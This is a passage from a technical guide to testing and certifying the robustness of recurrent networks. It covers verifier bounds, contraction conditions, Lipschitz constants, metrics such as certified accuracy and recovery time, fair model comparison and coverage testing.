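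The planes have to be valid over the whole rectangle, even if their samples come from only one region. In one dimension, for example, the chord of tanh between 1 and 2 is a valid lower line on that range, but extended to 0 it reaches 0.559, which is above tanh(0) = 0. The verifier would have to lower the line by 0.559 before using it on the range from 0 to 2. The weights must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. DeepPrism uses the same approach, but its published formula requires only that the weights add up to 1. Reimplementations should enforce both conditions.

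Lin and colleagues tested this version of DeepPrism at radii of 0.011 and 0.014 but not at 0.012. The table compares 16 regions against a single pair of planes for networks with 32 units.

| Frames | Layers | Single pair, 0.012 | Time | 16 regions, 0.011 | 16 regions, 0.014 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 83 | 1.8 | 89 | 72 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 68 | 3.6 | 97 | 96 | 38 |
| 4 | 3 | 59 | 5.3 | 95 | 83 | 72 |
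| 7 | 1 | 53 | 3.0 | 71 | 32 | 45 |

At a radius of 0.012, the result with 16 regions should lie between the values on either side. For the network with 4 frames and one layer, the gain can't be much more than 6 images, with 14 times the running time. For the two-layer network, the gain is about 28 images, with 11 times the running time.

These results also show how loose the simpler proofs were. An image that is safe at 0.014 is also safe at 0.012, so if the experiments used the same images, at least 96 were safe for the two-layer network at 0.012. With a single pair of planes, DeepPrism verified only 68, Prover 49 and RNN-Guard 25. The single-pair results made the one-layer network look more robust than the two-layer one, but the tighter proofs reversed the order. An evaluator should therefore rerun at least some failed proofs with a tighter method before comparing networks.

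Sixteen regions aren't always necessary. For the two-layer network at a radius of 0.014, four rectangular regions verified 93 images in about half the time. The direction of the cut also matters. Splitting each rectangle in two verified 86 images with the cut in one direction and only 54 with it in the other. With several planes per product, how each plane was fitted mattered much less, and Prover came close to DeepPrism.

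### Split the ranges of small LSTMs

Splitting can also tighten proofs for LSTMs. Halving the range of one factor reduces the minimum gap for the product by about half. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* tests splitting on small LSTMs that classify digits, using the same procedure as for vanilla RNNs. Instead of always splitting at zero, it chooses the point that leaves the smallest area between the curve and its bounding lines.

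The table shows how many failed proofs succeeded with splitting, out of the number that failed without it. Each cell covers 50 images.

| Frames | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

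For the network with 8 units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs at two frames but 15 of 50 at seven. The paper's conclusion that recovery peaks at two frames is partly a result of counting recovered proofs instead of calculating the share of failed proofs that were recovered. For the networks with 16 and 32 units, that share was highest with one frame, at 85% and 88%, but fewer proofs had failed with one frame, so there were fewer to recover.

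As with vanilla RNNs, the fixed limit on splits explains much of the decline on longer sequences. Gates make the shortage of splits worse, since an LSTM with 32 units running over 7 frames has 896 values inside its gates and new-content units.

A general-purpose verifier may be an alternative to these specialised tools. The same paper cites a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues that extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, including gate products. Before relying on such a tool for a recurrent network, an evaluator should check that it supports every operation in the unrolled network, including products of two values that both depend on the input. Comparing its bounds with those of a specialised verifier on a small LSTM is also worthwhile.

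### What the proofs cover

Most of the LSTMs in these digit experiments had at most 128 units and seven frames. The radii are also small. On images with 256 shades of grey, a radius of 0.012 is about three shades, and the seven-frame LSTM's average radius of 0.0056 is less than one and a half shades.

The speech results cover even smaller changes. A perturbation 80 decibels quieter than the recording peaks at 0.01% of the recording's peak. The average perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's first attack was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 280 times as large. The spoken-command experiments start at 100 decibels below the signal. If a recording uses the full range of 16-bit audio, a perturbation at that level is a third of the smallest possible change to a sample, so no other 16-bit file lies within the radius. DeepPrism verified 46% of the commands at this level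 with a single pair of planes, and 67% with 16 regions.

The speech proofs cover changes to the raw audio, not only to the features. Ryou and colleagues include the preprocessing in the proof by writing it as two matrix multiplications, with a squaring step after the first and a logarithm after the second. The proof handles the matrix steps exactly but needs separate relaxations for the squares and logarithms, which add error before the audio reaches the LSTM. This may be one reason the certified perturbations are so small.

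Running time limits the length of the sequences that can be certified. Du and colleagues report 9,851 minutes, almost a week, for Cert-RNN on an LSTM that reads web addresses with an average of 48 characters. They don't say clearly whether this is the time for one address or for the whole test. POPQORN took more than 24 hours to certify a single word for the LSTMs that read text.

### Test the verifier for mistakes

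A verifier with this many formulas can contain errors that make it certify unsafe inputs. Linear programming adds a numerical risk because solvers allow constraints to be off by a small tolerance. Prover's shift can correct this, but only if the search for the largest violation finds the right point and accounts for rounding.

A simple test is to run the network on many inputs from the perturbation set and check that every intermediate value lies within its computed range. In the worked example of Ryou and colleagues, the range given for the second component of the cell state is −0.79 to 0.62, but at an input of 1.2 that component is σ(1.6)·tanh(1.6) ≈ 0.767, outside the range. This may be only a misprint, because the published lower plane for the next product holds over the component's actual values. In a real verifier, such a range could invalidate the proof.

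The evaluator should also attack every certified input at its certified radius. If the attack finds even one failure, either the verifier has an error or the two tools are testing different networks or perturbation sets. Comparing the outputs of the verified and deployed networks on clean inputs first helps rule out a mismatch between the networks, such as two different versions of the GRU.

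## Bound the effect of perturbations on sequences of any length

A proof on an unrolled network covers only one sequence length, so it cannot cover a monitor that runs indefinitely. An LSTM proven safe over 7 frames may fail at the eighth. A guarantee for 500 frames needs 500 copies of the cell, and Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

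The alternative is to prove a property of the update rule. If every step shrinks the deviation carried over from the previous step by a fixed factor, the total deviation stays bounded for sequences of any length.

### Contraction

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(v) − f(v')‖ ≤ L ‖v − v'‖ for every v and v', so it never magnifies a difference by more than L. For an update h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t), two such constants matter:

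    same frame, different states:   ‖F(h, x) − F(h', x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h'‖
    same state, different frames:   ‖F(h, x) − F(h, x')‖ ≤ κ ‖x − x'‖

The update is a contraction if λ is below 1. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) calls a recurrent model stable if this holds for every input and pair of states.

Let e_t be the gap between the hidden states of a clean run and a perturbed one. If no frame changes by more than ε, then

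    e_t ≤ λ e_(t-1) + κ ε
    e_T ≤ λ^T e_0 + κ ε (1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ)  ≤  λ^T e_0 + κ ε/(1 − λ)

In the last expression, the length T appears only in a term that fades.

In the small network, h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t), each step keeps at most half of the earlier deviation and adds at most ε, so λ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The deviation is at most ε after one step, 1.5ε after two and 1.75ε after three, and stays below 2ε at any length. For the two-step input (0.4, 0.2), the bound of 1.5ε gives the certified radius of about 0.247 from the first section, against a true radius of 0.266. The bound of 2ε certifies a radius of about 0.185 for a sequence of any length that ends at the same hidden state of 0.371.

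With a recurrent weight of 1.1 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives about 1,164ε after 50 steps. Two hidden values between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so this bound is useless once ε exceeds 0.0017. The network can be very sensitive when its state starts at 0. If every input is 0, the state stays there, but an offset of 0.001 in every frame moves it to about 0.47 after 50 steps. The state can also rest near 0.503 without input, and if it has settled there, the same offset moves it by only about 0.004. The constant λ describes the state where the network is most sensitive, and the network may spend little time there.

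Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, use a more general property, incremental input-to-state stability:

    ‖h_t − h'_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h'_0‖, t) + γ(largest change to any frame)

β describes the effect of different starting states and fades to zero over time. γ bounds the effect of the input changes and is zero when there are none. A contraction has this property, with β(s, t) = λ^t s and γ(ε) = κε/(1 − λ). A network that is not a contraction can also have it, because the property allows a deviation to grow for a few steps before it fades.

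### Conditions on the weights

For a vanilla RNN, λ is at most the largest singular value of W, by the same argument as in the first section, and κ is at most the largest singular value of U. The evaluator can check whether the largest singular value of W is below 1 with a single matrix decomposition. Miller and Hardt keep it below 1 during training by reducing any singular value of W that reaches 1 after a gradient step.

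For an LSTM, the conditions are more complicated. Let f be the largest value that any forget gate can reach. Miller and Hardt require

    ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_o‖ < 1 − f,    ‖W_g‖ ≤ (1 − f)/4,    ‖W_f‖ < (1 − f)²

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute row sum. If a forget gate can reach 0.9, every row of W_f must sum to less than 0.01 in absolute value. These conditions make each step a contraction in the l_∞ norm. In the l_2 norm, Miller and Hardt prove contraction only over several steps taken together.

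Bonassi and colleagues give a different test for inputs between −1 and 1. It starts from the largest values that the gates, the new content and the cell state can take:

    f̄ = σ(‖[U_f W_f b_f]‖_∞),   likewise ī and ō
    ḡ = tanh(‖[U_g W_g b_g]‖_∞),   c̄ = ī ḡ/(1 − f̄)

    a = ¼ ‖W_f‖ c̄ + ī ‖W_g‖ + ¼ ‖W_i‖ ḡ
    q = ¼ ‖W_o‖ tanh(c̄)

Here ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute row sum and ‖·‖ the largest singular value. The number a limits how strongly a gap in the hidden state feeds into the cell state, and q limits its effect through the output gate. The LSTM is incrementally input-to-state stable if

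    f̄ + a ō + q (1 − f̄) < 1   and   f̄ q < 1

An LSTM with one unit, recurrent weights of 0.2, input weights of 0.5 and no biases satisfies the first inequality, with f̄ at 0.668 and the left side at 0.832. It fails Miller and Hardt's test, which here requires W_g to be below 0.09. Adding a forget-gate bias of 2, which lengthens the memory, raises f̄ to 0.937 and the left side to 1.26, so the LSTM fails both tests. It may still be stable, because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

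For GRUs, Bonassi and colleagues give the condition

    ‖W_n‖ (¼ ‖W_r‖ + r̄) + ¼ ‖W_z‖ (1 + n̄)/(1 − z̄) < 1

with row-sum norms throughout and r̄, z̄ and n̄ defined like the bounds for the LSTM.

### From a bounded deviation to a certified radius

A bound on the hidden state certifies an answer only if the deviation is too small to use up the margin. Liu and colleagues derived their guaranteed radius of 0.0886 for one class of digits this way. They first bound the change in the predicted class probabilities p:

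    ‖p − p'‖ ≤ η ε,   where η = κ ‖W_c‖ / ((1 − λ) √m)

W_c is the classifier's weight matrix and m is the number of classes. D is the smallest distance, over all correctly classified training sequences of a given class, from the clean probabilities to a point where another class would win. Any sequence whose frames all lie within D/η of one of those training sequences is classified correctly.

The factor √m is a mistake that comes from claiming that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√m. The correct constant is 1/2. If two classes are tied at a probability of 0.5, raising one score by a small amount d and lowering the other by d moves each probability by d/2, however many other classes there are. With ten classes, Liu and colleagues' constant is 0.316, which is too small. Using 1/2 instead reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.0886 to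 about 0.056, if the rest of the calculation is right. Their experiment couldn't easily have revealed the error, because it added the same offset to every feature and so tested only one direction of change.

An evaluator can avoid softmax by working with the scores. If v is the difference between the weight vectors of the correct class and a wrong class, and all norms are Euclidean, the wrong class can't win as long as

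    ε < margin × (1 − λ) / (κ ‖v‖)

The margin matters as much as λ. If a clean sequence leaves the small network's hidden state at 0.01, changing the last input by about 0.01 flips the answer, however quickly the network forgets earlier inputs.

### Compute a tighter Lipschitz constant

Multiplying κ, ‖v‖ and 1/(1 − λ) assumes that one perturbation can achieve the worst case for all of them, which is often impossible. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, bound the whole computation at once. Their method, RNN-SDP, compares two runs of an unrolled network. If the inputs to one tanh differ by a and its outputs by b, then b lies between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. The method looks for the smallest L, and a nonnegative weight w_i for every hidden unit at every step, such that

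    ‖Δy‖² − L² ‖Δinput‖² + Σ w_i b_i (a_i − b_i) ≤ 0

for all possible differences between the runs. The sum can't be negative, so the first two terms alone must be at most zero, which makes L a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers can find the global optimum. The input here includes the initial hidden state, which matters for models that restart often from an uncertain state.

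In the small network with a fixed initial state, the exact constant over two steps is √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118. Dividing 0.371 by this constant certifies an l_2 change of 0.332 over the whole sequence; the true minimum is 0.356. The constant stays below 1.155 for sequences of any length.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on 100 vanilla RNNs that predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. Training penalised any recurrent matrix with a largest singular value above 1 and stopped only once the value was below 1. To check how tight the bounds were, they searched for the most sensitive inputs by gradient ascent from five starting points. For one step, the certified constant was less than 1% above the largest value found. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap was about 30%. They attribute this gap to the relaxation rather than to a weak search, but they don't test this.

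They also drew 10 million random pairs of inputs. Random sampling always found less sensitivity than gradient ascent, and the gap grew with sequence length. Bonassi and colleagues suggest estimating γ from many simulated runs because the formula based on the weights is conservative. Sampling can miss the most sensitive inputs, so such an estimate may be too low to serve as a certificate.

Restricting inputs to between −1 and 1 lowered the certified constant by only 1.1% on average, probably because tanh is steepest near zero, which the restricted range still includes.

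For networks that produce an output at every step, Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound each output separately and take the largest constant. A single constant for the whole output sequence cannot understate the sensitivity of early outputs, contrary to their argument, because it also has to cover perturbations that leave all later frames unchanged. Separate constants are still more useful, since each applies directly to one prediction.

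RNN-SDP still unrolls the network, so each result covers one sequence length. The certified constants levelled off within about ten steps, but that doesn't prove they would stay level for longer sequences. Keeping the singular values of W below 1 provides that guarantee.

### Stable eigenvalues can hide early growth

Engineers often call a linear system stable if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. This condition is weaker than contraction. In the first section's example, W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], both eigenvalues are 0.5, but W can amplify a deviation tenfold in one step.

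Sengupta and Friston explain such behaviour by non-normality. If a matrix is normal (W Wᵀ = Wᵀ W), its eigenvalues determine how much it can amplify a vector, but this isn't true of non-normal matrices. They detect the problem using the pseudospectrum, the set of all eigenvalues that W could have after a change of size at most δ. In the example, changing the bottom-left weight from 0 to 0.025 moves one eigenvalue from 0.5 to 1.

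The Kreiss matrix theorem connects the pseudospectrum to early growth. Let ρ_δ be the largest absolute value in the pseudospectrum, n the size of the matrix and K the largest value of (ρ_δ − 1)/δ over all δ. Then

    K  ≤  largest ‖W^k‖ over all k  ≤  e n K

For the example, K is 5.05, so the peak amplification is between 5.05 and about 27.5. The actual value is about 10.

Sengupta and Friston also computed Henrici numbers, which measure non-normality and are zero for a normal matrix. They report values from 0.8 to 6 for trained networks. Their pseudospectra for the film-review networks suggest that deviations could grow over a few steps. The evidence is weaker for LSTMs and GRUs than for vanilla RNNs, because Sengupta and Friston analysed each gate's matrix separately, and a gated network doesn't repeatedly multiply its state by any one of these matrices.

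Their argument doesn't apply to a vanilla RNN whose weight matrix W has a largest singular value below 1, since every step then shrinks the deviation. Their rescaling method doesn't ensure this. It divides W by an estimate of its largest singular value from one round of power iteration, and this estimate can be too low, which leaves the rescaled matrix with a singular value above 1.

Deviations can also grow at first in a network that is incrementally input-to-state stable. If deviations in the second unit of the example are weighted 100 times as heavily as those in the first, the weighted deviation shrinks to at most 56% of its previous value at each step. The network is therefore stable in this sense, with β(s, t) = 100 × 0.56^t s, but this bound allows a hundredfold increase at the start. A report that a network is "stable" is therefore little evidence of robustness unless it also gives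 β and γ and compares them with the margin.

### The cost in memory

A contraction forgets old perturbations because it forgets all old inputs. Miller and Hardt show that dropping every input more than k steps back changes the hidden state by at most δ if

    k ≥ log(κB / ((1 − λ) δ)) / log(1/λ)

where B is the largest possible size of a frame. The table shows both sides of the trade-off for κ = B = 1 and δ = 0.001.

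| λ | Largest deviation at any length | Steps that determine the state to within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2ε | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10ε | 88 |
| 0.99 | 100ε | 1,146 |

Some tasks rule out contraction. The small network with a recurrent weight of 1.1 can store one bit, because without input its state settles near 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the sign it started with. In a contraction, two runs that receive the same inputs must converge, so the network would gradually lose the bit. Bonassi and colleagues make a similar point about physical systems with unstable equilibria, where forcing the network to be stable may produce a poor model.

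Miller and Hardt trained each network with and without the stability conditions to measure how much the conditions worsen performance. Lower scores are better on every task except slot filling, which labels the words of a travel query and where higher scores are better.

| Task | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyphonic music (loss) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
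| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Constraining the networks to be stable barely hurt the vanilla RNNs but made the LSTMs clearly worse at language modelling. Miller and Hardt attribute most of this loss to overly strict conditions. They tuned the training settings for the unconstrained networks and reused them for the stable ones. They also found that the unconstrained language models behaved like contractions on real text, over blocks of about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. Cutting off the distant past didn't hurt the unconstrained LSTMs, which suggests they made little use of it.

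This is a good reply to the objection about memory, but it doesn't provide a robustness guarantee. Miller and Hardt looked for the worst pair of hidden states by gradient ascent, which can miss worse pairs, and they used only inputs from the data, while an attacker can choose others. A network that contracts over 80 steps can also amplify a perturbation before those steps are over. And the results don't show that a looser condition would recover the lost accuracy and still allow a proof.

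Liu and colleagues' results on digits also suggest that making an LSTM stable lowers its accuracy at most slightly. Their unconstrained LSTM reached 94.56% accuracy, and the stable versions ranged from 94.04% to 95.05%, depending on how strongly training shrank the weights.

### Invariants and reachable sets

Even if a network isn't a contraction, it may be possible to prove a limit on its hidden state by using an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and remains true after every update. The small network's bound of 2ε is an invariant. If the deviation is at most 2ε before a step, it is at most 0.5 × 2ε + ε = 2ε afterwards.

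Jacoby and colleagues search for invariants automatically. Their example is a network with one ReLU unit that adds each input to a stored value and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the stored value before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at the first step, when the value is 0, and each update adds at most 3, so the output at step 5 is at most 15.

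The verifier needs only one copy of the network, with the step number and stored values as extra inputs. It tries to prove that a candidate is an invariant, then uses it to try to prove the required property, and adjusts the candidate if either proof fails. Jacoby and colleagues report that this was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks. The method still requires a maximum number of steps to be set, but raising it doesn't enlarge the network. It also bounds each stored value separately, which can lose relationships between units. The paper leaves LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

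Reachability methods compute a set that contains every state the network can reach. One way to represent it is a star set, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines as

    x = c + α_1 r_1 + ... + α_l r_l,   with C α ≤ d

A star set generalises the zonotopes from the previous section by allowing linear constraints that link the coefficients. A linear layer changes only the centre c and the directions r_i. A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits the star in two, and each half gains one constraint. The sets stay exact, but their number can double with every such unit at every step, so verifiers often use a single larger star instead. *NNV* (2020) presents a verification tool built on star sets and reports that exact analysis of feed-forward networks is much faster with them than with general polyhedra. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio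 Classifiers* (2023) extends the tool to LSTMs, with a whole audio sequence as the input star.

Following the stars step by step covers only sequences of a fixed length. But if every state reachable in one step from a set S is also in S, then S is an invariant and the result holds for all later steps.

When no such set is available, Bonassi and colleagues suggest estimating the reachable outputs from random runs. The evaluator needs at least (2/p)(ln(1/b) + 1) runs to be confident that a new run leaves the estimated set with probability below p, where b is the accepted chance that this claim is wrong. For p = 1% and b = one in a million, that is 2,964 runs. The guarantee covers each run only up to the length simulated and, like other results from random trials, doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

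## Compute the metrics and compare models fairly

Attacks and certificates give results for one sequence at a time. To describe a whole model, the evaluator has to combine these results. Small decisions about how to do this, such as how to count misclassified inputs, can change which model ranks higher.

### What each metric measures

| Metric | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break at a given radius | How accurate is the model at this radius, at best? |
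| Certified accuracy | Share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe at a given radius | How accurate is it at this radius, at worst? |
| Attack success rate | Share of correctly classified inputs that the attack breaks | How often does this attack turn a right answer into a wrong one? |
| Mean radius | Average certified radius or average attack radius | How large a change does the model tolerate on average? |
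| Worst-decile radius | The radius that 90% of inputs exceed | How small a change endangers the weakest inputs? |
| Per-step sensitivity | The radius when only frame t can change | Which frames matter most to the answer? |
| Error amplification | Change in the forecast divided by change in the input | Does a forecaster magnify input errors? |
| Recovery time | Steps from the end of a fault until the output is close to that of a clean run and stays there | How long does a fault affect a live output? |

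Suppose a network misclassifies sequence A and classifies B, C, D and E correctly. The attack radius is the size of the smallest change the attack found that causes a misclassification.

| Sequence | Certified radius | Attack radius | Status at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | already wrong |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | safe |
| C | 0.04 | 0.09 | unknown |
| D | 0.12 | 0.20 | safe |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 | attack succeeds |

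At a radius of 0.05, the verifier can prove only B and D safe, so certified accuracy is 40%. The attack fails on B, C and D, so accuracy under attack is 60%. The true accuracy against the worst change lies between these figures, and here it must be either 40% or 60% because only C is unresolved. A stronger attack might break C, or a tighter proof might certify it.

The attack breaks one of the four correctly classified sequences, a success rate of 25%. The two attack metrics are related by

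    accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)
                     0.60 = 0.80 × 0.75

The success rate can mislead if clean accuracy differs between models. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack, the success rate is 33%. If another's falls from 70% to 56%, the success rate is 20%, although the second model is right less often both with and without the attack.

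### Averages and weak inputs

The mean certified radius of the four correctly classified sequences is 0.07, and their mean attack radius is 0.1175. If the misclassified sequence, A, is included with a radius of zero, the means are 0.056 and 0.094. The 0.056 is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarises certified accuracy across all radii.

Leaving misclassified inputs out of the mean radius can make a less accurate model look more robust. Suppose one model classifies five inputs correctly, with radii of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01. Its mean radius is 0.064. If a second model has the same radii on the first three inputs but misclassifies the last two, its mean over correctly classified inputs is 0.10.

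Du and colleagues certify only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so their curves of verified accuracy start at 100% regardless of clean accuracy. On film reviews, their vanilla RNN is 76% accurate and their LSTM is 82% accurate. Assigning misclassified reviews a radius of zero would lower the average certified radius from 0.0207 to about 0.016 for the RNN, and from 0.0080 to about 0.0066 for the LSTM.

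A mean can also hide inputs with almost no protection. For the vanilla RNN that detects toxic comments, Du and colleagues report a mean radius of 0.0332 with a standard deviation of 0.0243, so the radii vary widely between comments. The worst-decile radius shows how small the radii are for the least protected inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it is roughly the 100th smallest radius. If the model misclassifies more than 10% of inputs and these count as zero, the worst-decile radius is zero. In that case, it is more informative to report clean accuracy separately and compute the decile over correctly classified inputs.

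A small certified radius doesn't prove that an input is weak. In the example, E is certainly weak, because the attack succeeds at 0.03, but C could be safe up to almost 0.09.

### Frames, forecasts and live outputs

Per-step sensitivity has the same problem. Du and colleagues certified each word separately in five toxic comments. In one of them, "stupid" had the smallest radius, 0.0178, which they take as a sign that the radii identify important words. But the opening word, "this", had almost the same radius, 0.0183, while "junk", later in the comment, had a radius of 0.0334.

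In all five comments, the last word had a larger radius than the first. Looser proofs for early frames could explain this, as with the pen movements. Attacking the same word in several positions would help separate the effect of the word from that of its position.

For a forecaster, the worst error amplification is

    largest value of ‖forecast(X') − forecast(X)‖ / ‖X' − X‖

over the perturbation set. Suppose the small network's final state, h_2, is a forecast. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 lowers it by 0.131, an amplification of 1.31 in the l_∞ norm. Raising both by 0.1 raises it by only 0.115. The evaluator should report the largest value found and, if possible, a proven limit, which is 1.5 for this network over two steps. When inputs and outputs have different units, dividing each by its standard deviation makes the ratio easier to interpret.

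The ratio of faulty to clean error used in the fault benchmarks can also be misleading. If a fault raises one model's error from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratios are 2 and 1.2, although the fault added 0.1 to both. The evaluator should therefore report the clean and faulty errors as well as their ratio.

To measure recovery time, the evaluator runs the clean and faulty sequences side by side. In the linear network with W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], suppose the output is the first unit and a fault changes the second by 0.01. The output's deviation over the next steps is

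    step          0      1      2      3      4      5
    deviation     0      0.1    0.1    0.075  0.05   0.031

With a tolerance of 0.04, the recovery time is five steps. A script that stops at the first step within the tolerance would return zero, because the fault hasn't reached the output yet.

Some networks never recover; for example, if a network stores one bit and a glitch flips it, the output can stay wrong until another input resets it. An average over only the sequences that recovered would hide such cases, so the evaluator should also report the share of sequences that hadn't recovered by the end of the recording.

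### When a radius ranks the verifier

A certified radius depends on the network's true robustness and on how much of it the verifier can prove:

    certified radius = r* × share of r* that the verifier can prove

For one vanilla RNN that reads each digit image in two frames, Cert-RNN verified about 75% of the images at a radius of 0.01, while POPQORN verified about 25%. The network was the same, so the difference came entirely from the verifiers.

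Comparing two architectures with a single verifier can have the same flaw. The vanilla RNN's radius on film reviews (0.0207, against 0.0080 for the LSTM) may be larger only because the verifier's proofs are looser for the LSTM.

The evidence on width is also confounded. For LSTMs that read digits in two frames, Cert-RNN's average radius fell from 0.0176 with 32 units to 0.0167 with 64 and 0.0143 with 128. Du and colleagues suggest that extra units give an attacker more to exploit and make the network generalise worse. Test accuracy doesn't support the second explanation, since it was 96.0% for the narrowest network and 97.4% for the widest. For LSTMs that read digits in one frame, the radius fell from 0.0187 with 32 units to 0.0178 with 64, then rose to 0.0184 with 128.

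Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend with three other verifiers. The table covers LSTMs with four frames and one layer, and extends the earlier counts of verified images (out of 100, at a radius of 0.012) to 128 units.

| Verifier | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-Guard | 40 | 53 | 62 |
| Prover | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| DeepPrism | 83 | 88 | 93 |

All three verifiers verified more images for wider networks, but the gap between the narrowest and widest networks was 41 images with Prover and 10 with DeepPrism. If the verifiers received the same images, at least 38 of the 55 images that Prover failed to verify at 32 units were safe. Most of the apparent effect of width under Prover therefore came from loose proofs.

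The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Du and colleagues changed one frame at a time and averaged the radii, while Lin and colleagues changed the whole image and counted successes at one radius. The two groups also trained different networks. Neither study establishes whether width makes an LSTM more robust.

### What an attack on the same models would settle

An attack gives an upper limit on each model's robustness, which makes a conclusive comparison possible:

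    model 1 is more robust than model 2 if
    model 1's certified radius > model 2's attack radius

On the film reviews, if an attack broke the LSTM with an average change below 0.0207, the vanilla RNN's guaranteed radius, the RNN would be more robust on average. If the attack needed larger changes, the ranking would remain open. No attack alone could show that the LSTM is more robust, because its guaranteed radius of 0.0080 is below the RNN's. Showing that would require a tighter proof for the LSTM, with a radius above the one at which an attack breaks the RNN.

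A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same reviews, with the same allowed changes and the same word vectors. If each network learned its own vectors, a change of 0.01 could mean something different in each. Using only reviews that both models classify correctly keeps differences in accuracy from being counted as differences in robustness.

DeepPrism verified 93 of 100 images for the 128-unit LSTM. If an attack broke at least 8 of the same images for the 32-unit LSTM, the wider network would be more robust at that radius. If it broke 7 or fewer, the comparison would remain undecided.

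Using the same images also makes the statistics more informative. Suppose DeepPrism fails on 17 images for the narrow network and on 7 for the wide one. If those 7 are among the 17, the results differ on 10 images, all in favour of the wide network, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. If none of the failures overlap, the split is 17 to 7, which would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one applies. Even a clear difference would apply only to these two trained networks.

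### Compare defences

Du and colleagues also used Cert-RNN to compare four defences on vanilla RNNs with 32 units, certifying 500 examples per test. The first two defences train the model on inputs altered by FGSM or PGD. The third is interval training, which Jia and colleagues used against word substitutions. The fourth trains the same way but uses Cert-RNN's own bounds. The paper gives two sets of radii for toxic comments, one in the discussion of the first three defences and one in a later table.

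| Training | Toxic comments, discussion | Toxic comments, table | Film reviews | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0205 | 0.0332 | 0.0207 | 0.0361 |
| FGSM | 0.0258 | | | |
| PGD | 0.0238 | | | |
| Interval bounds | 0.0416 | 0.0428 | 0.0219 | 0.0702 |
| Cert-RNN's bounds | | 0.0436 | 0.0224 | 0.0730 |

In the first set of figures, adversarial training increases the radius slightly and interval training doubles it. In the second set, interval training increases it by only 29%. If 0.0332 is also the right baseline for the first set, adversarial training reduced the radius.

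One possible explanation is that the discussion quotes medians, which the accompanying plots mark, while the table gives means. A few comments with very large radii would raise the undefended network's mean radius well above its median. In that case, interval training mainly helped the comments with small radii. The benefit also depends on the task, since the radius nearly doubled for web addresses but rose by only 6% for film reviews.

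Interval training may also favour networks that are easy to verify. Consider two networks that compute the same score from one input, x = 0.1, and whose score has to stay positive:

    network 1:   s = x
    network 2:   s = 3x − 2x

Both networks fail only when x falls by 0.1. But interval arithmetic treats the two terms in network 2 as independent. This gives a lower bound of 3(0.1 − ε) − 2(0.1 + ε) = 0.1 − 5ε and a certified radius of only 0.02. Turning network 2 into network 1 would multiply the certified radius by five without changing any answers. Interval training rewards such changes as well as real gains in robustness.

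Cert-RNN tracks shared terms, so it would certify both networks up to 0.1. It still loses precision when it relaxes tanh, but less if training has kept the units in the range where tanh is nearly linear. Training on Cert-RNN's own bounds gave the largest radii in the table, by 2% to 4%, but those radii were also measured with Cert-RNN, which may favor that training method.

The larger radius is still useful to someone who needs a proof, because the guarantee holds. Training on bounds can also improve true robustness, as ARC training did in the exhaustive tests on film-review sentences. To find out whether a defence does so here, the evaluator should attack every trained network and certify it with a verifier that was not used in training.

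### Internal-state coverage

Software testers measure how much of a program their tests run, because code that no test runs may contain an undetected fault. Several tools apply the idea to recurrent networks by recording which internal states the test sequences reach. Coverage describes the tests rather than the network, because it measures how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised.

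Huang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use coverage to guide the search for failures. The earlier paper on their tool, *testRNN* (2019), defines three measures for LSTMs:

- Cell coverage is the share of cells whose change in value exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.
- Gate coverage applies the same idea to the forget gates.
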